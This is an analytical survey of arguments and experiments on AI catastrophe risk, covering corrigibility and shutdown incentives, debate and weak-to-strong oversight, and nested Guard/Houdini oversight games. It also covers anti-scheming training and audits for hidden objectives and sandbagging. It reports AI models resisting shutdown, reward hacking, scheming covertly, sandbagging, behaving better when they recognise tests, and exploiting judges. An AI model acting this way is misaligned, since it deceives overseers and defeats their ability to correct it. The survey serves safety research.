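A more damaging objection, from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad offers himself as an analogy. He would like more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

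Thorstad also criticises the method of counting. Suppose that engineers replace the single "off" state with a sealed network of thousands of harmless states, in which the machine does nothing but count forever. By Turner's theorem, most rearrangements of the machine's values would now favour entering the network and staying there. If the number of states is a poor reason to expect machines to shut themselves down, it is also a poor reason to expect them to resist shutdown. Counting works only if the goals are close to random, and developers do not choose them at random. The theorems therefore help us understand systems that give no weight to human control, but they can't be used to estimate how likely developers are to produce one.

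### Building a machine that accepts shutdown

If a system accepted correction whatever its other goals were, developers could fix mistakes in those goals later. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues called this property corrigibility in a 2015 paper. Thorstad (2026) lists their four conditions for it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible system tolerates or helps attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

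Meeting all four conditions is harder than it looks. Suppose a system expects to score 10 if it keeps working and 4 if someone shuts it down. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. Designers could remove that reason by adding a bonus of 6 for being shut down, which makes the two outcomes equal. But the system would then have no reason to repair the button if it breaks, or to build the same arrangement into any new program it writes. If the bonus were slightly too large, the system would have a reason to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues examined several such schemes and reported that none met every condition.

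Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They modeled a robot that aims to satisfy one person's preferences but is unsure what they are. The robot has a plan, which it can carry out without asking or propose to the person, who can then switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, and that the person knows which value is correct.

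| Robot's choice | Plan is good (60%) | Plan is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes the plan and lets the person decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision tells it something it did not know. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the incentive to defer as

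Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0},

where U is the plan's value to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan of that value. Here Δ is 6 − 2 = 4.

The robot's incentive to ask shrinks when the person makes mistakes. Let p be the robot's probability that the plan is good, and q the probability that the person makes the wrong call. With these stakes, and p at least one half, asking is worth 10(p − q) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). The robot therefore gains by asking only if q is less than 1 − p. At 60% confidence it will defer to someone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at 99% confidence that limit falls to 1%, and few people are that reliable about complicated plans.

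If the robot's confidence is justified, overriding the person benefits them. People need an off switch for when the robot is confident but wrong. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that programmers can cause such misplaced confidence by setting up the robot's beliefs incorrectly. The game also assumes that the robot cares only about what the person wants. A robot with some other goal would learn nothing from the person's decision that gave it a reason to accept being switched off.

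In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that cover a wider range of agents. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and is otherwise competent. Suppose people have a 50% chance of pressing the button if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower this to 10%. The first theorem shows that, under some mild-looking conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will lower the chance, and one that prefers it pressed will raise it. The second suggests that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third shows that agents patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept a larger loss.

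One of the conditions is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad thinks this concedes too much. His dog would rather eat the things it finds on a walk than leave them, but it drops them when he tells it to. Likewise, an AI system that prefers to keep working might prefer to stop once someone asks it to, because the request is evidence that something is wrong and because the system gives some weight to what people want. This fairly describes how a well-trained system would behave, but Thornley set out the problem because developers might fail to produce one, and he argues that a reliable aversion to tampering would itself be difficult to train.

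He avoids the problem by dropping a different assumption. He proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would rather write five good reports than three before a noon shutdown, but it has no preference between writing three before a noon shutdown and nine before an evening one. This gap in its preferences differs from indifference. Someone who cannot choose between careers in law and medicine will usually still be unable to choose if the law firm adds £10 to the salary, whereas an indifferent person would take the extra money. An agent with such gaps should have no reason to spend effort hastening or delaying its shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also relies on such gaps, and combines them with the uncertainty that made the off-switch robot defer.

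Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, found some experimental support. They trained agents to collect coins on a small grid, where stepping on a certain square delayed the end of the game. The agents were rewarded for varying the length of their games at random while collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had, and they learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. If a game lasts two steps, or five when the agent delays the end, such an agent will delay it only half the time, even when the extra steps would bring in a thousand coins. That loss may be acceptable where people, not the agent, decide how long a job should run. A bigger doubt is whether the training would carry over from a small grid to an agent that can write code and send email.

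### Whether training can set the goals

Thorstad's replies, LeCun's safety terms and the off-switch game all depend on developers being able to give a system roughly the right goals. MIRI thinks they cannot. Engineers write only the procedure that trains the network, and they cannot read the network's goals from the numbers inside it. MIRI divides the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem.

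Its main analogy is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People came to like sweet and fatty food because it once went with good nutrition. Then they became clever enough to invent junk food, and the liking no longer led them to good nutrition. MIRI expects training to produce stand-in goals of this kind, which look right until the system is capable enough to find better ways of satisfying them. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues more abstractly that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals, so it cannot determine which one the system has.

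Machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave the most direct reply in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Developers can adjust a neural network after every bad decision, which evolution could not do with a person's brain. They can read and change every number in the network, and the standard training method adjusts all of them a little at each step in whatever direction improves the result. They can also copy a system, run it through thousands of invented situations and undo any change they dislike. Parents and governments shape people's values tolerably well with far less access.

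This seriously weakens the evolution analogy, but developers can be able to change every number in a system without knowing which changes to make. Training depends on how someone has scored the system's behaviour. A system that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims can get the same score as one that behaves well because it expects to be retrained otherwise, and training then does not favour the first. Access to a system's internals would solve this problem if developers could use it to tell the two apart.

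Belrose and Pope (2024) make a further argument that applies to every attempt to count possible goals. There are vastly more networks that memorise their training examples and fail on everything else than networks that learn the underlying pattern. Anyone who counted them would predict that machine learning never works, but it does, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

The same objection undermines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and show that in some unfamiliar situations nearly all of those functions would lead it to avoid shutdown. On that assumption, Thorstad writes, a system that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to steal it. Real systems generalise better than that. When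 Thorstad gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, the single goal of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the trials, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

MIRI would not count that as evidence, because a system can give the right answers in an ethics test without having the values behind them. This is true, and it makes the premise hard to test from conversation alone. Thorstad accepts that systems will be misaligned to some degree, since one that valued green tea slightly too much would qualify. But the argument needs systems that give so little weight to people's wishes that they would override them completely. MIRI expects this because it thinks a very capable system would push any stand-in goal to extremes. That is plausible for a system that tries to maximise one simple goal, but much less so for one with many goals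 that limit each other, as people have.

### Intelligence and power

MIRI pictures a minimal superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, since these would not speed up as much as their thinking. It still expects them to find ways to test less, and to win any conflict for the same reason a modern army would beat a medieval one.

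The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that intelligence leads to power so directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but are far more powerful because of their tools, knowledge and institutions. An AI system gets its power in the same way, mostly from what people connect it to. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on measures that do not depend on the system's goals. Operators can give it only the permissions a task needs, log and audit what it does, and install fail-safes. Defenders can also use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to hand over important decisions, with regulators and insurers slowing the process in the riskiest areas.

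Their distinction weakens MIRI's comparison with chess. Stockfish beats every human player from an equal position, but it would lose to a decent club player if it started with only its king and pawns. A new superintelligence would also start with very little. MIRI replies that the real world has far more possible moves than a chessboard, so people could guard against a hundred kinds of attack and still miss the one the AI used.

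How well limited permissions and audits would work depends on how capable the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor are not really describing a superintelligent system, because they doubt that AI will outclass trained people with ordinary software in most of the tasks that matter for power. If a system did, it would be better than people at finding gaps in these controls. There is also some evidence that AI systems can gain power without being given it. The agents that compromised another company's systems in the summer of 2026 took access that nobody had given them. However, they were in a test of their hacking ability, and they were a long way from controlling anything that a society depends on.

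Commercial pressure also works against slow adoption, because each of Narayanan and Kapoor's controls reduces the speed and autonomy customers pay for.

### Only one chance

Most technologies became safe as people learned from accidents. MIRI believes this will not work for superintelligence, because the failure it is most concerned about would leave nobody able to fix it. It also thinks testing beforehand does not solve the problem, since a system that cannot take over is in a different situation from one that can. Watching a candidate use power in a board game would tell you little about whether they would abuse great power. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to sending out a space probe, which engineers cannot reach after launch, and to computer security, where a clever opponent will look for the one case the designers forgot.

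Narayanan and Kapoor expect a more gradual process, in which a system has to prove itself in low-stakes work before anyone trusts it with more, and its faults show up on the way. This has been true so far, and developers have changed their practices after failures they survived. It would stop being true if a system could recognise which failures would make people distrust it and avoid those until they no longer mattered. It might also stop being true if capabilities improved so quickly between versions that lessons were out of date before people could apply them. Gradual deployment therefore depends on how well people can notice faults while they are small, and it leaves the most room for correction when progress is slow.

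### Which premises carry the argument

The premises do different amounts of work, as becomes clear when we suppose each one false while the others stay true.

| If this were false | What would change | What danger would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence pursues goals | The system would have no reason of its own to resist safeguards | Misuse, and people who build agents anyway |
| Most goals favour staying on and gaining resources | People could switch a faulty system off and correct it | Harm done before anyone notices |
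| Its goals will differ from the intended ones | Safeguards against the system itself would matter much less | Misuse by whoever directs it |
| It outmatches its overseers | Containment could work even on a badly misaligned system | Careless operators |
| The first serious failure may be final | Developers could improve safeguards by trial and error | Serious but recoverable accidents |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on a similar argument in 2021. Leaving aside his estimates of whether people will build capable agents by 2070, he gave a 40% chance that aligning them will prove much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He then gave 65% to some of the misaligned systems seeking power in harmful ways, 40% to this growing into the disempowerment of all humanity, and 95% to that being a catastrophe. These multiply to about 10%. If we raise only the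 figures for the difficulty of alignment and for full disempowerment to 95%, the result is about 56%. (Carlsmith later raised his own overall estimate, from about 5% to more than 10%.)

MIRI's figure of more than 90% needs much stronger support. If its five premises all had to hold, each would need to be about 98% likely given the ones before it. MIRI could answer that several routes lead to the same disaster, so the argument might hold even if one premise is false. But the critics' objections are strong enough to make 98% hard to defend for either the claim that training will miss badly or the claim that people could not stop the resulting system. Instrumental convergence adds little to the argument by itself, because it becomes dangerous only in a system that already gives human control too little weight.

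The present-day claim requires a much lower probability than that. Thorstad shows that MIRI's side has not proved that training will produce catastrophic goals, but nobody has proved that it won't, so his criticisms do not refute the claim.

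## Experiments in which weaker overseers check stronger systems

Two of MIRI's premises are that training will miss its target and that a superintelligence will outmatch its overseers. Both depend partly on whether people can judge the work of a system more capable than they are. Researchers can't test this on a superintelligence, so they test it on a small scale by having people or weaker models oversee stronger models.

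Much alignment training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers decide what gets rewarded. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run, so they would have to rate how good it looks, and training would then favour code that looks good. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits errors in its scoring instead of doing the task.

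People can fail at oversight jobs much smaller than containing a superintelligence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied a lot between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed. So overseers may not notice when a job is too hard for them to check.

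Scalable oversight tries to fix this by giving the overseer help, usually from other AI systems. In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. With its help, people did substantially better than either they or the assistant had done alone. The assistant made mistakes, but it was not trying to mislead them.

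### The theory of debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a method in 2018 for overseeing a system that may be dishonest. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, either a person or another model. Training rewards whichever model the judge picks. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

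Suppose a model gives a total for about a million numbers, and the judge has time for only a few simple checks. The opponent disputes the total. The first model must then give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the opponent picks the half it disputes. After 20 rounds of halving, only one number is in dispute, and the judge can look it up. If the total was wrong, at least one subtotal must have been wrong in every round, so an honest opponent can always lead the judge to the error.

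Irving and his colleagues proved that if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any question in the class PSPACE, a result that *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it contains far more problems than the judge could solve alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict, and the number is small even for complex tasks.

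Perfect play is a strong assumption. In the example, the honest opponent always knew which half was wrong, but a real one might know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. A dishonest model could exploit this by supporting its conclusion with 1,000 steps, one of which contains an error that neither side can find. If the opponent challenges a step at random, the judge will almost always find that step correct. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

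To address this problem, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in 2023 in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation and the dishonest side gains nothing from having exponentially more. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues dealt with obfuscated arguments directly in a scheme called prover-estimator debate. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other gives a probability for each instead of having to name the false one. In our example, the second model might give every step a 99.9% chance of being correct, which makes the conclusion only about 37% likely if the steps are independent.

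But if the second model had given each step 99.99% instead, the conclusion would have been about 90% likely, so a tiny error in judging the steps would reverse the verdict. The 2025 guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose outcomes do not depend on such small errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents the best possible protocol for this class of problems among those that learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. The theory does not establish how many of the questions people would want to ask a superintelligence have stable arguments.

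A model can also win a debate honestly and still behave badly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows that a model could argue honestly and follow every rule but still disclose in its arguments information it should have kept secret.

### Debate with real judges

Akbir Khan and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models argued about a story that they could read and the judge could not. After the debates, language-model judges answered 76% of questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

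These results may reflect the finding of evidence more than the judging of arguments, since the debaters could quote parts of a text that the judge had never seen. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Debate did better on every task, but consultancy was fairly easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Where debaters and judges had the same information, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves. The comparison with consultancy still has some practical relevance because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's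 answer is already in a form of consultancy.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain the mixed results. A stronger model proposed answers to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each answer was correct. The judge always read the proposer's defence, and in some runs it also read comments from a critic that was free to agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two it made no measurable difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

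Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and that further rounds added nothing. But in the theory, repeated rounds are what let a weak judge settle questions far beyond its own ability. The experiment therefore supports asking for a second opinion, but it doesn't show that repeated rounds extend a weak judge's reach in practice.

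*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments that recruited 507 people as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific topics, and about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. Consultancy did not help. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Combining the judges' answers in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When language models were the judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due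 to chance.

In the other experiment, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to pick the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two models. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include padding, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim designed to stick in the reader's mind. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side accused the right person. None of the four techniques had a significant effect alone, and the researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge. The result therefore applies to manipulation already selected for its effect, which is the relevant case for training because training would also select whatever arguments sway the judge.

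Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens when models are trained to win. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge saw the model's written solution but not its private reasoning. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward went up while its accuracy went down. When a second copy of the model acted as critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

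However, in early runs the critic's arguments grew longer, and it began to win almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limiting arguments to 150 words fixed this. Kenton and colleagues think a model will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, critics did learn to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In both cases the researchers could detect the problem because they knew the correct answers.

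### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Debate tries to make the overseer's judgements better. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, asked instead how much a strong model could learn from judgements that stay bad. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered,

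PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong student's accuracy after learning from it, and C is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the copy 90% and the student 75%, the PGR is 0.5.

GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model that trained it, though it could have simply copied that model's mistakes. On 22 language tasks, with a teacher of about GPT-2's ability, it typically recovered around half of the gap between the teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to encourage confidence in its own predictions, even where they conflicted with the teacher's labels. This likely worked because a large model already understands the task from its earlier training and only needs the labels to show which task people want done. Results were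 much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This was the most worrying result because companies use such predictions to train their models' behaviour.

Burns and colleagues list two reasons why their test may be too easy. GPT-4 had already been trained on human-written text that shows what good answers to these tasks look like, but no such text exists for superhuman work. A superhuman model might also be very good at predicting what its human overseers would say, so it could more easily learn to imitate their errors. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that success depends on the teacher being accurate and realistically confident. It also warns that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student learn the teacher's mistakes.

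In April 2026 Anthropic reported a much higher score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had used to develop it.

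This is some evidence against the tractability claim, since it suggests that AI can speed up safety research. But the models involved were tiny by current standards, and when the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the half-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to score well without using the weak teacher, which the researchers detected and disqualified. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a program that marked them against the correct answers. People trying to align a superintelligence would not have such a program for the work they most needed to check.

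### Chains of overseers

Developers might avoid having to oversee a far more capable system directly. They could align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to oversee a more capable one, and continue in small steps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and tries to calculate how often it would succeed.

They treated each step as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, a system trying to defeat oversight. They gave both players Elo ratings, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

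p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues had models play each other and rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini. A Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and wins about one game in 11 when it is 400 points behind. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The 14 models' ratings there ranged from 1103 to 1377.

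The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play at all, then rise steadily with its general ability, and level off once it plays perfectly. Results roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game, where players take turns adding one to four to a total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The researchers then tested four games that resemble oversight.

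| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two answers after three rounds of argument | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The Houdini hides a malicious function in a program, and the Guard inspects it | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
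| Wargames | An AI system at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The percentages are the Guard's chances of winning with the best possible number of steps. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest, but a judge who flipped a coin would win half the time, so it represents almost no oversight. In the other three games, the Houdini wins roughly nine times out of ten. The least and most capable models were only 274 points apart, so Engels and colleagues extrapolated all these figures from their fitted lines rather than measuring them in matches at that gap.

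The games are also imperfect stand-ins for real oversight. In Backdoor Code, the more capable Houdinis won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better. Success in Wargames depended on what the narrator wrote, and a model that can describe an escape may be unable to carry one out. These weaknesses make the exact percentages doubtful, but the differences between games still suggest that designers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer has a natural advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

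Breaking a large gap into steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that one extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. Let A be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D the gap between their ratings in the game. With n equal steps, the chain holds with probability

p(n) = (1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400))^(−n).

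Engels and colleagues illustrate a chain with A = 500 and D = 300. With one step, the Guard is 300 points behind and wins 15.1% of the time. With two steps, a model of intermediate ability plays the Houdini in the first game and the Guard in the second. Each Guard is only 50 points behind and wins with probability 42.9%, but both Guards have to win, which happens 18.4% of the time. The table below adds a much easier case for the overseer, in which the first Guard starts 300 points ahead (D = −300).

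| Number of steps | Chain holds, Guard 300 points behind | Chain holds, Guard 300 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 84.9% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 92.1% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 91.6% |

Extra steps help a little in both games and then start to hurt. In the harder game, even the best chain fails more than four times out of five. In the easier game, the best chain fails about 7% of the time, and if developers repeated the process for each new generation of AI, the chance that every chain had held would fall to about half after nine generations. Engels and colleagues point out that US standards require the risk of core damage in a nuclear reactor to be below one in 10,000 per year. They also prove that, when both sides gain equally from general ability, a chain beats a single step only if the Guard already has an advantage over a Houdini of the same general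 ability.

The calculation may overestimate the chance that oversight succeeds, because it assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy Guard once its own overseer has won, and catching a model in one deception doesn't make it honest. The steps may not be independent either, since a fault that the first Guard misses can carry over to later steps. On the other hand, real developers could run many checks at each step and go back if something looked wrong, whereas the calculation assumes a single game with no second attempt.

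### Overseeing work that nobody can mark

In each of these experiments, someone other than the overseer knew the right answer or a program could work it out. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a version with human overseers, known as sandwiching, in which non-experts use a model to do a task and experts then mark the results. Such tests can show whether a method works up to the level of the best available experts. Above that level nobody can mark the results, so a method that has stopped working could look the same as one that still works.

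Developers would then have to extrapolate from how a method's error rate changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. The evidence on this is mixed. Engels and colleagues found that success generally falls as the gap widens. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit in training, but that one more round of debate made up for it. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, critics helped most in the most capable pairings. But in all of these studies, the overseers and systems were models that a member of the public might have trouble ranking after a short conversation. The gap between people and a superintelligence would be much larger, and widest in the fields where people most needed help.

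A superintelligence might also differ from the tested models in its motives, which a wider gap in test scores would not capture. The Houdinis deceived their Guards because they were prompted to, and the strong models in weak-to-strong training had no reason to resist learning. A superintelligence with aims of its own might have such a reason, and two such systems in a debate might cooperate against the judge instead of exposing each other's lies. Engels and colleagues did not study collusion.

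These experiments do not refute the present-day claim. None of the measured success rates is close to what engineers accept for a nuclear reactor, even though the gaps in ability between overseer and system were far smaller than the gap between humans and a superintelligence. The experiments also offer little support for the impossibility claim. The theorems about debate are evidence against it, because they describe conditions under which a judge can correctly settle questions far beyond its own ability. Nobody yet knows how to make a real debate between powerful systems meet those conditions.

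## Experiments in training and inspecting models for safety

Overseers would have less to check if a system had safe aims to begin with. Researchers have used training to make models deceive, scheme and cheat less, often by a large measured amount. It is much harder to tell whether such training changed a model's aims or only its behaviour in tests. To find out, researchers study the numbers inside the model and read the reasoning it writes as it works.

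### Training a model not to scheme

A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, reported trying to train two OpenAI models not to scheme. Scheming is hard to observe directly, so they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test.

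Researchers wrote a short set of rules against covert action and deception, and trained models to reason about those rules before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations covering more than 180 situations, most of them very different from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal they had given it earlier, though further probing still turned up misbehaviour.

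A thirtyfold reduction in covert action that carries over to new situations is evidence against the tractability claim. It is still far from adequate for a superintelligence, since a system performing a million tasks at o3's improved rate would act covertly 4,000 times.

A bigger problem is that the models' reasoning often included remarks that they seemed to be in a test. The researchers found that this belief made covert actions rarer and its absence made them more common, so they could not rule out that recognising tests explained part of the improvement. Evaluation awareness can also grow without safety training. In a separate OpenAI training run for capabilities, the share of cases in which the model showed such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

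### Models that recognise a test

The central difficulty with behavioural evidence is that good results can mean either that a model has safe aims or that it recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 5%. If more training raises that share to 96%, the measured rate will fall to 0.4%, even though the model behaves exactly as before in real use.

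Developers can make tests more realistic, but they have to keep doing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. The trend so far is in that direction. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

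Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI researchers were surprised to find that models that often reason about how they will be graded heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This may be partly because of what the models think a test measures. A model might, for example, ignore a warning because it thinks the test is about finishing the job. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

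That is reassuring about everyday faults, where developers can compare the tests with records of real use. But it does not answer MIRI's objection that a system unable to take over is in a different situation from one able to do so.

### Audits of a planted aim

Researchers can test whether inspection works by giving a model a secret aim and seeing whether people who don't know the aim can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers during training. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about reward models' supposed odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to satisfy those preferences. The model learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, including things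 its users had not asked for, and not to reveal why.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. This is good evidence that access to more than a model's answers helps, and it counts against the tractability claim. But the task was easier than a real audit would be. The teams knew there was something to find, and a search of the training data could turn up the invented documents, which would not exist if the aim had arisen by accident.

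*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. A model might do this to hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models, some of which secretly underperformed, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Studying the models' internals was more promising than studying their answers, but behaviour the first team had trained into the models could mislead the simplest methods. Training a model further on a correct example brought out its full ability. However, this sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

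The two games show that success depends on the kind of secret and on how hard someone has worked to hide it. People did the hiding in both games, so we can't infer from them how well a superintelligence would hide an aim if it understood the auditors' methods.

Outside auditors are now starting to do this kind of work on leading companies' models. Apollo has agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will test four claims:

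- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Overseers could detect the reasoning behind it.

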